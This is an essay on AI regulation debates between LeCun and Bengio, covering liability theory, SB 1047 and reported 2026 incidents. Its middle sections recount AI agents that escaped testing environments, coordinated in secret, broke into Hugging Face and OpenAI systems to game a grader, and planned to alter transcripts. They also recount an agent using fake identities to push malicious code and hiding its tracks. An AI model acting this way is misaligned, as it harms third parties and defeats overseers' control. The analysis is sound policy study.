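3. The user chooses that use, or the deployer does (the organisation that builds the technology into a product or service).
4. Legal duties belong with whoever chooses the use.
5. So the law should govern users and deployers, not the developers of general models.

In his Senate testimony, LeCun compared AI to the microprocessor and the internet, which people also use for good and bad ends. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, a 2023 discussion of a proposed pause in AI development, he said he was "all for regulating products that get in the hands of people". He saw no point in regulating research, because that would hold back knowledge that could make the technology safer.

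The other speaker was Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, he compares an AI model to an electric motor. A motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor. If the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful.

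This is a good argument against holding developers liable for everything anyone does with a model. It is weaker against a duty to take reasonable care, which a developer can meet even if someone later causes harm. The comparison also depends on how much of the harmful work the technology does. A motor contributes little to a guided bomb, but GLM-5.3 did the skilled work in the Firefox attacks. The law sometimes controls general-purpose materials as well as their uses. Many governments restrict the sale of ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, because people can make explosives from it.

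### A hospital, an attacker and an agent

The tool view works well when a company builds a product for reading X-rays on top of a general model and sells it to hospitals. The product's safety depends on the scanner, the patients and how far doctors trust the results, and the model's developer may know none of this. The company and the hospital choose the use, and a regulator can find them both. LeCun noted in his 2025 talk, transcribed by Digital Watch, that medical AI must already go through testing much like a clinical trial and get a government agency's approval. He said chatbots face no such rules because their risk of major harm is small.

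But the company might find that the underlying model misreads a rare fracture and be unable to fix it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) warns that firms adapting someone else's model may disable its safety features by accident, or lack the access they need to make it safe. Every product built on the model could have the same fault, so the model isn't entirely neutral. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, favours regulating applications but also supports disclosure rules, so that people who use a model know enough about it. Those rules would presumably put at least a light duty on developers.

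Suppose someone downloads an open-weight model, uses it to break into a hospital's network and leaves no trace. The tool view is right that defenders can use the same model, that the harm came from the break-in, and that only the attacker chose it, but it offers no remedy. Breaking into the network is already a crime, and a further duty on someone nobody can find won't change anything. Bengio made a similar point in the debate over California's SB 1047. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) quotes him as saying that "a trivial box-checking exercise", such as forbidding illegal activity in the terms of service, can't remedy irreversible harm from open models.

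If the hospital sued the developer, the developer could argue that the attacker's decision broke the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) discusses this defence in cases where users get around a model's safeguards, and argues that it should cover only sophisticated attempts, because otherwise developers could build weak safeguards and still rely on it.

Supporters of the tool view can also argue that new duties on developers would come too late for many attacks. Lawfare describes a hacker who often gave Claude only vague instructions and let it work out the rest. It adds that a model running on the hacker's own computer could now do the same. Rules on future models can't prevent this kind of hacking, but they could matter for abilities that no published model has yet.

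In the third case, a business gives an agent an ordinary task, and the agent breaks into another company's computers to finish it. The user chose the task but not the break-in, so this case contradicts the premise that users choose how a model is used. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the July break-in at Hugging Face involved "dangerous actions that no human directed", mainly by a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

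OpenAI was arguably the user, because testing a model is using it. LeCun's complaint about badly designed sandboxes fits this reading. But if "use" includes whatever a developer does with its own unreleased model, a law on uses has to govern developers too.

When an AI agent belongs to a customer, the customer and the developer can blame each other, or both can blame the agent. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that naively applying agency law, which covers people who act for others, could let operators avoid liability by failing to control their AI.

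### Harm before there is a product

Bengio wants duties to begin earlier. In his 2023 statement to the Senate forum, he aimed his main recommendation at developers who *intend* to build AI that could be catastrophically dangerous.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) explain why rules on use may miss dangers from a model's own behaviour, although they don't favour rules on models either. A model that learns to deceive people during training can deceive its first customer. Customers can do little to detect this, and they may be the victims. If an AI system blackmails its user, for example, a rule on users makes little sense.

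Other risks never involve a customer. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful algorithm, or hire someone who sabotages its internal safety systems. It might also use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets. A rule on uses could cover the trading, but not the theft or the sabotage.

Jérémie Harris, co-founder of the AI security firm Gladstone AI, raised a more practical objection in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published on openparliament.ca. He said nobody can list all the uses of a general model, so regulating them one by one is a losing game of "whac-a-mole". He limited this argument to the more extreme risks and wanted rules on applications for the others.

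Rules on uses can also be more burdensome than rules on developers, because far more people use AI than build it. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI affecting people's access to jobs, loans and other services. An employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad.

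### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

The economics of law offers a rival to the premise that duties belong with whoever chooses the use. The rival principle is that the cost of an accident should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Manta's *Best Cost Avoider* traces the idea to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. Calabresi and Hirschoff turned it into a test for strict liability, which makes a party pay even if it wasn't careless. Under their test, a court would ask which party was in the best position to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison.

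Suppose a fault in a general model will do $10 million of harm across 500 hospitals, or $20,000 each (all numbers are invented). The developer can repair the fault for $2 million. The hospitals can guard against it with their own checks, at $50,000 each or $25 million in total. The developer can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, and its repair would save society $8 million. But if only the hospitals are liable, each would rather risk a $20,000 loss than spend $50,000, and the fault remains. They could jointly pay the developer $4,000 each to repair it, but every hospital would prefer to let the others pay.

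If one hospital's badly adjusted scanner causes the harm, the hospital can fix the scanner cheaply, and the developer may not know about the problem. Which party can prevent the harm at the lowest cost therefore depends on what went wrong.

In the case of the untraceable attacker, liability can't reach the person who could most easily have prevented the harm. The hospital can update its software, and the developer can test the model before publishing it. Because nobody can recall published weights, any duty on the developer has to apply before release. In the agent case, the developer can train the agent better and the customer can limit its access.

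*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports a growing consensus, with various caveats, that developers can prevent harm from frontier AI at the lowest cost. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites earlier studies that reached a similar conclusion. By contrast, *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) would place liability for an open model first on the deployer who adapts it. That makes sense when the deployer is a company selling an X-ray product, which can be found and is probably insured, but not when it is an attacker.

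The calculation also has to include what society loses by taking a precaution. Testing a model may take few resources, but withholding its weights deprives every legitimate user of them. Willison (2024) quotes Howard's warning that if creators of general tools are liable, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will be able to make them.

### Rules between models and uses

Most governments with AI laws have moved away from regulating only the uses of AI. The EU, for example, began with rules on uses and later added rules for general-purpose models. By August 2026, three US states had passed laws on safety frameworks for frontier AI, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that existing frameworks largely share measures such as risk assessment but differ in what they govern.

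Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies. Their sample law covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A rule on companies can cover security, staff vetting and models that are never released, and it exempts small firms.

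It also avoids relying on the amount of computing used to train a model. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's computing threshold. But a developer below a spending threshold could still publish a dangerous model, especially if it started from someone else's open weights.

A rule triggered by measured capability would apply once tests showed that a model could do something dangerous, such as write working attacks on web browsers. Testing is the most direct way to identify a dangerous model, but Ball and Ramakrishnan object that such a rule gives developers a reason not to test. Dangerous abilities may also appear during training, when they are hardest to measure.

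Lawmakers could combine the two triggers. A company's spending would determine whether it had to test its models, and the results would determine its further duties. Companies required to test could not avoid those duties by skipping the tests, but cheap models from smaller developers would still be exempt.

A third approach divides duties along the supply chain, from the developer to the deployer. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to show why this may work better than regulating deployers alone. In the simplest version of their model, a developer adds an amount of safety *g* and a deployer then adds *d*, so the product's total safety is *s* = *g* + *d*. Safer products earn more, and the two firms share the revenue. Their profits are

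$$U_G = \delta r s - c_0 g^2, \qquad U_D = (1-\delta)\, r s - c_1 d^2$$

where *r* is the revenue per unit of safety, δ is the developer's share, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ set the cost of adding safety. If *r* = 4, the firms share revenue equally and both costs are 1, the results are:

| Rule | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Total safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
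| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Deployer must bring the product to 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Developer must reach 1.2, deployer 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

The weak rule on the deployer makes the product less safe than no rule. The developer knows the deployer must reach 1.8 anyway, so it stops spending on safety. With suitable rules on both, the product is safer and both firms earn more, because each can count on the other's contribution. The model assumes customers pay for safety and the deployer obeys the law, so it applies to the hospital product but not to the attacker.

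Courts can also divide liability after harm occurs. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes a Colorado law that divides liability between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases according to each one's share of the fault. If a court applied that principle to a $10 million cyberattack and assigned 95 percent of the fault to the untraceable attacker, the hospital could recover only $500,000 from the developer. Under joint and several liability, the developer could owe the hospital the full $10 million, which comes close to what Ng fears for motor manufacturers.

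*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) proposes that regulation cover the entire chain of risk for each use, not only AI companies. For the cyberattack, that could mean requiring hospitals to update their software and keep backups, which would help protect them no matter which model the attacker used.

### Does the tool view require controllable AI?

In the 2025 talk, LeCun predicted that each of us will be like the boss of a team of possibly superintelligent assistants. The tool view fits this prediction well, because if the assistants reliably do what their boss wants, users decide how the AI is used, and harm that nobody requested is rare.

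Comparing an AI assistant to an employee suggests how the law could treat harm the assistant causes. Employers are usually liable for harm their employees do in the course of their work, even if they didn't order it. Users with the same liability would choose an assistant carefully. But this works only if users can judge an assistant in advance and can afford to pay for the damage.

People can also hold the tool view without believing that AI will stay under control. According to *How should AI be regulated?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that requiring a company to make its model safe may not stop serious attackers, who can get around its protections. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, shares LeCun's worry that rules on development favour large companies. Neither argument depends on whether AI obeys its users. LeCun himself applied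 the tool view in 2021 to facial recognition, which has no goals of its own to control.

Someone can believe that AI is controllable and still think the law should govern models as well as their uses, because a perfectly obedient model would also obey a person who used it to break into a hospital.

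## Are AI systems too weak for frontier rules to make sense yet?

A person can accept that the law should govern models and still think it is too early to write the rules. LeCun argued along these lines in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, had just resigned and written on X that the field urgently needed to work out how to control systems much smarter than people. LeCun replied that researchers would first need the beginnings of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. He compared Leike to someone in 1925 who urgently wanted to make transoceanic jet travel safe, before anyone had invented the turbojet.

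### The house-cat argument

LeCun thinks that before an AI could outwit people in the physical world, it would need at least a cat's ability to predict how things around it will move and to plan a jump it has never made. Since no AI has these abilities, he sees no near-term risk of a takeover, and he doubts that anyone can design safety measures for a machine nobody knows how to build.

LeCun made much the same argument in Seoul in October 2026. Nam (2026) quotes him in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* as saying that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can do without training, and that no car has reached "level five", the ability to drive itself anywhere a person could. 박 reports that LeCun also said AI will improve gradually in many separate fields, so no system could suddenly dominate humanity.

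This argument combines three claims: that LLMs will not reach human-level intelligence, that today's LLMs can't do serious harm, and that rules written now would fit the wrong systems. LeCun states the first outright but is less absolute about the second. At VivaTech in June, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he compared fears about AI and security to email, which brought spam and scams that people then fixed.

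### LeCun's record of predictions

| Date | What LeCun said | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | No model trained on text alone, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that pushing a table also moves the object on it | Wrong; language models could answer such questions by 2023 |
| 2024 | LLMs are bad at mathematics | Out of date; LeCun now makes an exception for mathematics |
| January 2026 | The industry's focus on LLMs is leading to a "dead end" (NYU's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026)) | Undecided |
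| June 2026 | There will be no "country of geniuses in a data center next year" | Undecided until the end of 2027 |

LeCun has often underestimated what models can learn from text and other symbols, but he has been much more reliable about robots. His opinion on whether LLMs can hack therefore deserves less weight than his opinion on whether they can do the physical work in a kitchen.

### Mathematics, software and housework

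In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859 (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). LeCun told his Seoul audience that LLMs are good at mathematics and coding because these involve predictable sequences, but this proof was hardly predictable, since mathematicians had failed to find one for 167 years.

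A better explanation may be that a computer can check a proof or a program, so developers can let a model make a huge number of attempts and reward the ones that work. Clearing a table is harder to practise this way, because each attempt takes time and can break the plates. If this is right, hacking is more like mathematics than like clearing a table, because an attack on a computer either works or fails.

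Other office work falls in between. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The best agent scored 2.5 percent a year earlier. LeCun can point out that the model still fails most projects, though the rate of improvement should worry him.

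The physical gap he describes is real and matters for the most extreme risks. In The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio says AI might one day no longer need people to do things in the physical world, and that one extreme result could be the destruction of humanity. Until robots can repair power lines and make computer chips, an AI that killed everyone would soon lose its electricity. This is a good reason to think such a scenario isn't imminent.

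LeCun's comparison of AI systems to cats is a poor reason to think that LLMs can't do serious harm. A cat is far better than any robot at jumping onto a shelf, but it can't break into a server. Bengio similarly says that shutting down a banking system would be "very, very serious" even though humanity would survive it.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the exploit worked. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. Most of the agents in the attack ran on the unreleased research model, and about 5 percent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

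According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble had started in May, when agents in training discovered that they could leave notes for one another in a shared store of software packages. Some used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. In late June, other agents gained administrator access to the store. A security alert on 27 June led staff to this activity, but the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the store. OpenAI then discovered the takeover, fixed the flaw and resumed testing on 7 July.

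The next day, one agent concluded that its task was impossible and asked for help by creating a folder in the store with the message as its name. Within hours, more than 50 agents were using folder names as a message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next, using about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files. The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI, and spent six days at OpenAI.

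The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags and got a perfect score, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected the grader to check their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check, yet the agents spent days looking for ways to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked.

On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed online. By 13 July, agents had run their own code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

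Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents might be responsible until 20 July. The agents had meanwhile also broken into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI stopped running and training the research model on 25 July.

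### Claude Mythos 5 in the British test

That same day, an unrelated AISI test in Britain began to go wrong. AISI was running seven models on simulated computer networks, where each agent had to solve a hacking challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took actions against real people or organisations on the live internet. Of the 19 such actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two from a single run with GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 so took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five, though one agent was responsible for most of the activity.

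That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the activity on 28 July, and it has found no resulting harm.

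The agents had no instructions either to deceive anyone or to avoid doing so. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge look impossible to solve without going beyond the permitted targets. But agents misbehaved in other runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

Mythos 5 might have treated the people it targeted as part of a fictional exercise. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) tested this explanation by replaying the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't reduce the rate of attacks. Yet when asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much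 of the improvement would carry over to real use.

### Leaky sandboxes or loss of control?

In the interview published on 1 October, LeCun told Forlini that the OpenAI agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent likewise held OpenAI's management responsible. In Seoul, LeCun gave a similar explanation for recent AI-related attacks on South Korean financial firms, blaming weak sandboxes and a lack of security expertise, according to JRJ. Bengio, in his October letter, described "the recent loss of control over AI agents". The two readings lead to different expectations:

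| | If LeCun is right | If Bengio is right | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Agents follow them | Agents break them when that helps them reach a goal | Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway |
| Containment | Competent engineers can keep agents in | Capable agents find ways out | OpenAI missed clear warnings, but agents also found flaws that nobody knew about |
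| Concealment | Agents have no reason to hide anything | Agents hide behaviour that people would stop | At least 20 percent of the agents studied showed interest in altering their transcripts, to fool the grader |
| Shutdown | People can switch agents off | Agents eventually resist | OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and shut the models down |

There is plenty of evidence for LeCun's complaint about engineering. OpenAI had about two months of warning signs and gave many agents the same login for the shared store. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the instructions and software it uses for its public products could reduce the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. AISI let the agents in the British test run without any network sandbox, which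 was what most surprised the developer Simon Willison. Anthropic has reported four more incidents in which a testing partner told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access but had mistakenly connected it to the internet.

LeCun is wrong, however, that the agents did exactly what people had asked. ExploitGym's instructions were to use only the specified flaw. When the attack started, over 90 percent of the agents that had been on the message board for several hours quickly joined in, although they wrote in their reasoning that it was out of scope and unethical.

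The agents did something closer to what OpenAI had rewarded. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a hidden program. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of behaviour increased during training. The agents were therefore following a badly specified goal, which is one of the sources of danger in Bengio's theory.

Better sandboxes would help, but researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. The British case doesn't fit the "leaky sandbox" explanation, because the agents used internet access that AISI had given them. LeCun could call that even worse engineering, but if he counts every incident as bad engineering after the fact, no incident can be evidence against him. It would be fairer to test whether agents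 still break out of a system that independent security experts had approved beforehand.

Bengio's phrase also goes further than the evidence. Losing control in the full sense means that people can't stop or correct an AI system, and OpenAI stopped this one once it noticed, although it took about a week to notice. The agents gathered passwords and administrator rights to help them cheat on a test, which fits Bengio's claim that almost any goal can lead an AI to seek power. They showed less of the self-preservation he fears, and some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. The investigators also found that agents that explained why they wanted to alter their transcripts were trying to trick the automated grader, not people.

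Some caution about these findings is sensible because OpenAI chose the dates that Wijk and colleagues could examine and had the right to remove confidential details from their report. The investigators also had so much to read that they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack.

Even so, the July incidents are enough to reject the claim that LLMs can't do serious harm. The agents found unknown flaws and broke into a real company without human direction. The harm was limited partly because their goal was a test score. Someone could give similar agents a much worse goal, such as shutting down a hospital.

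### Would rules written now fit the wrong systems?

LeCun's third claim is his best. If the most capable AI of 2030 plans with a world model, a law built around how developers train chatbots may not cover it. His aircraft comparison supports this. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952, and two Comets broke up in flight in 1954. Investigators traced the disasters to metal fatigue, a danger engineers had underestimated until the aircraft was flying.

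But governments regulated aviation before they had jets. In 1926, one year after LeCun's example of the imaginary safety campaigner is set, the US Congress passed the Air Commerce Act, under which officials licensed pilots, certified aircraft and investigated accidents. Those rules were useful for propeller planes, and governments later revised them for jets. Investigating crashes was useful for both.

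Some AI rules likewise don't depend on the system's design. A rule requiring developers to investigate when their agents take over an internal system, or to tell a company that their agents have broken into it, would make sense for both LLMs and LeCun's own machines. Such a rule would have applied to OpenAI in early July, before the attack on Hugging Face began. A detailed standard for controlling superhuman AI is much more likely to be written for the wrong kind of system, because nobody can test it on a superhuman one.

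### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, on limited evidence, they may impose rules that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may be too late to prevent the harm.

A simple calculation shows how LeCun's three claims affect the choice. Suppose that clear evidence of a danger would appear *e* months before the harm starts, but that a government needs *r* months to bring rules into force. If *r* is larger than *e*, waiting leaves people unprotected for *r* − *e* months. Acting early is then worth its cost *C* if

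$$p \times q \times h \times (r - e) > C$$

where *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *q* is the share of the harm that early rules would prevent, and *h* is the harm per month. With six months of warning, 18 months to bring in the rules, *h* = 10 and *C* = 20 (all invented), the condition becomes *p* × *q* > 1/6. Rules that prevent half the harm are worthwhile if the danger is more than 33 percent likely. Rules that fit the wrong systems and prevent only a tenth of it aren't worthwhile even if the danger is certain.

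LeCun's doubts about LLMs lower *p* and *h*, and his point about unknown designs lowers *q*. Bengio's argument depends mostly on *h*. If the harm is 1,000 a month instead of 10, even the rules that prevent only a tenth of it are worthwhile once *p* is above about 1.7 percent. Two people who agree on the evidence about today's models could therefore disagree about whether to wait because of how bad they think the worst case could be.

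OpenAI faced a small version of this dilemma. Stopping the test on 27 June would have delayed some research and might have seemed excessive, since the agents hadn't yet attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI now accepts that it could have responded faster to some of the early signals. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last. If it is, *e* may be close to zero for the next serious incident.

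### What would satisfy each side?

Taken literally, LeCun's remark means that rules make sense once someone has a design for a system smarter than a cat. His examples from Seoul suggest more practical tests, such as a robot that does unfamiliar housework or a car that drives itself anywhere. These are sensible tests of physical intelligence, but rules on hacking should not depend on them, because LLM agents broke into Hugging Face when, by LeCun's own account, no machine could pass either test.

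LeCun's prediction about a "country of geniuses" has a clearer date. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses the phrase for a large number of AI systems that each match top experts across many fields. If such systems exist by the end of 2027, LeCun will have been wrong about the speed of progress, whatever their design. If they don't, Bengio can still say that less capable agents caused the incidents of 2026.

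Bengio wants proof of safety before a dangerous capability arrives, so his standard doesn't depend on a date. In his October letter he wrote that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". No evidence could meet that standard if it is taken literally, because nobody can prove that a powerful system carries exactly zero risk. His guardrail design is more practical, because it lets an agent act when the estimated risk is below a threshold. He could say what threshold would be low enough for a whole system and who should measure the risk.

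LeCun's own work may also make his argument obsolete. His company expects to demonstrate its first systems by November 2027. If those systems can predict the results of their actions and plan as well as a cat, the design he said was missing will exist, and he will no longer be able to say that it is too early to work out how to control it.

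## What did SB 1047 require, and why did the two men take opposite sides?

In 2024, LeCun and Bengio took opposite sides on a California bill, SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February. The legislature finished passing it on 29 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

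Bengio backed the bill from the start. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* quotes Bengio calling it a major step towards the requirements he had recommended to legislators. LeCun opposed it from at least June. Much of their argument concerned drafts that Wiener later changed, so it is best to begin with the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

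### Which models the bill covered

A model trained from scratch was a "covered model" only if its training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices.

The bill would also have covered a fine-tuned model, meaning an existing model that someone had trained further, if the original was a covered model and the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the numbers of operations every year, but it could not have lowered the dollar amounts.

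The bill placed duties on the "developer", meaning whoever trained the model or did the expensive fine-tuning. A startup that spent $1 million adapting a covered model had no duties as a developer. But the bill also counted a "group of persons acting in concert" as a developer, so a coalition like LeCun's Tapestry project would have qualified if its model exceeded both thresholds. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face raised this problem in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024). He supported more accountability but said the bill overlooked models trained by public bodies, charities and groups of researchers.

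### What counted as a critical harm

The bill was about "critical harms", which it defined as:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carries them out or gives precise instructions
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
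- other harms of comparable severity

The first two items deal mainly with misuse, and the third with the kind of agent Bengio worries about.

SB 1047 did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This is a rule about marginal risk, but "elsewhere" did not include other covered models. A developer therefore could not have excused a release by pointing out that a rival's covered model already gave the same instructions. This would have stopped each release from raising the baseline for judging the next.

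### What a developer had to do

Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harms, including harms that might follow if other people modified the model. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and give the state's attorney general the full version on request.

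The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping training and switching off every copy it controlled. The duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded.

Before releasing the model or putting it to use, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep detailed test records and take reasonable care to add safeguards. The bill barred release if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. The developer made that judgement without asking a regulator for permission, but the attorney general could later challenge it in court.

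From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents. The bill would also have barred them from punishing employees who warned the state about a dangerous model, even one too small for the bill to cover, and required them to provide a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company.

The attorney general could sue for damages and court orders. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could also seek a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, or up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model whose training compute cost $120 million, the maximum penalty would be $12 million for a first violation and $36 million for a later one.

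### What the August amendments changed

Wiener amended the bill in mid-August after talks with companies, academics and open-source developers. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains the changes from the point of view of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

| | Earlier draft | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Reasonable assurance" of safety | "Reasonable care" |
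| Statement to the state | Under penalty of perjury | No new criminal liability |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency, with a nine-member board to approve its rules |
| Civil penalties | Possible before any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Fine-tuning | No minimum cost | More than $10 million |
| Specific safety tests | Set out before training | Recorded before release |

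These concessions changed several clauses that Andreessen Horowitz (2024), the venture capital firm also known as a16z, had criticized in a letter to Wiener on 2 August. The firm argued that executives would have to swear to vague predictions of risk, and that the new division could widen the law almost at will.

Anthropic, which had asked for many of the changes, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed. LeCun did too, and in September he signed *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, an open letter to Newsom, as a professor at New York University. His opposition therefore didn't depend on the clauses Wiener had removed.

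### Would it have stopped Llama 3.1 405B?

In July 2024, Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, the most capable open model of its time. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total was

$$6 \times (405 \times 10^{9}) \times (15.6 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

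Meta's technical report gives the same figure, which is 38 percent of the bill's computing threshold. SB 1047 covered only models that passed both the computing and cost thresholds, so Meta could have published Llama without any duties under the bill. It is harder to judge whether Llama passed the cost threshold. Meta reported 30.84 million hours of chip time, which would cost $62 million at $2 an hour and $123 million at $4.

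Andreessen Horowitz's letter lists Llama 3.1 405B among existing models above 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is true but irrelevant, because this lower threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. In June, Lennart Heim, a RAND Corporation researcher, had told TIME that the bill would not cover any existing system.

But the exemption would not have lasted long. The same letter cites an estimate that training compute was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a Llama successor trained a year later would use about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations and probably cost more than $100 million.

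Meta could still have published that successor if it had taken reasonable care and found no unreasonable risk. It would have needed the ability to shut down copies on its own servers, but not copies on anyone else's. Li (2024) had warned in *California's well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem* that this "kill switch" would devastate open source, because developers would fear that programs they had downloaded would be deleted. The final text does not support that fear. Andreessen Horowitz had read the July draft as covering original models outside the developer's control, but the final definition clearly excludes them.

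The duty to consider modified copies was the more serious problem for open release. The bill counted removing safeguards as a "post-training modification." This wouldn't matter for a harmless model, but the developer of a model that could help attack a power grid would have had to show that it had taken reasonable care even though anyone could remove the protections. With current methods for tamper resistance, keeping the weights private might have been the only way to do that.

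The bill would not have ended open release in 2024, but it might have prevented the release of some later, more dangerous models. Bengio considered that one of its purposes.

### Bengio's case for the bill

*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (7 August 2024) called SB 1047 the "bare minimum for effective regulation". Lawrence Lessig is a law professor who founded Creative Commons, and Stuart Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. The letter pointed out that the bill required no licence and relied on companies' own assessments of risk. The bill also did not make companies strictly liable for a catastrophe.

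They thought some catastrophic risks could appear within years. Leading companies had already promised to take many of the same precautions, but the professors did not trust them to do so under commercial pressure. They especially liked the whistleblower protections, and they wanted California to act because Congress was gridlocked.

They also argued that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being held accountable for them. This argument is weak because a company has to pay for audits, lawyers and testing even if no catastrophe happens.

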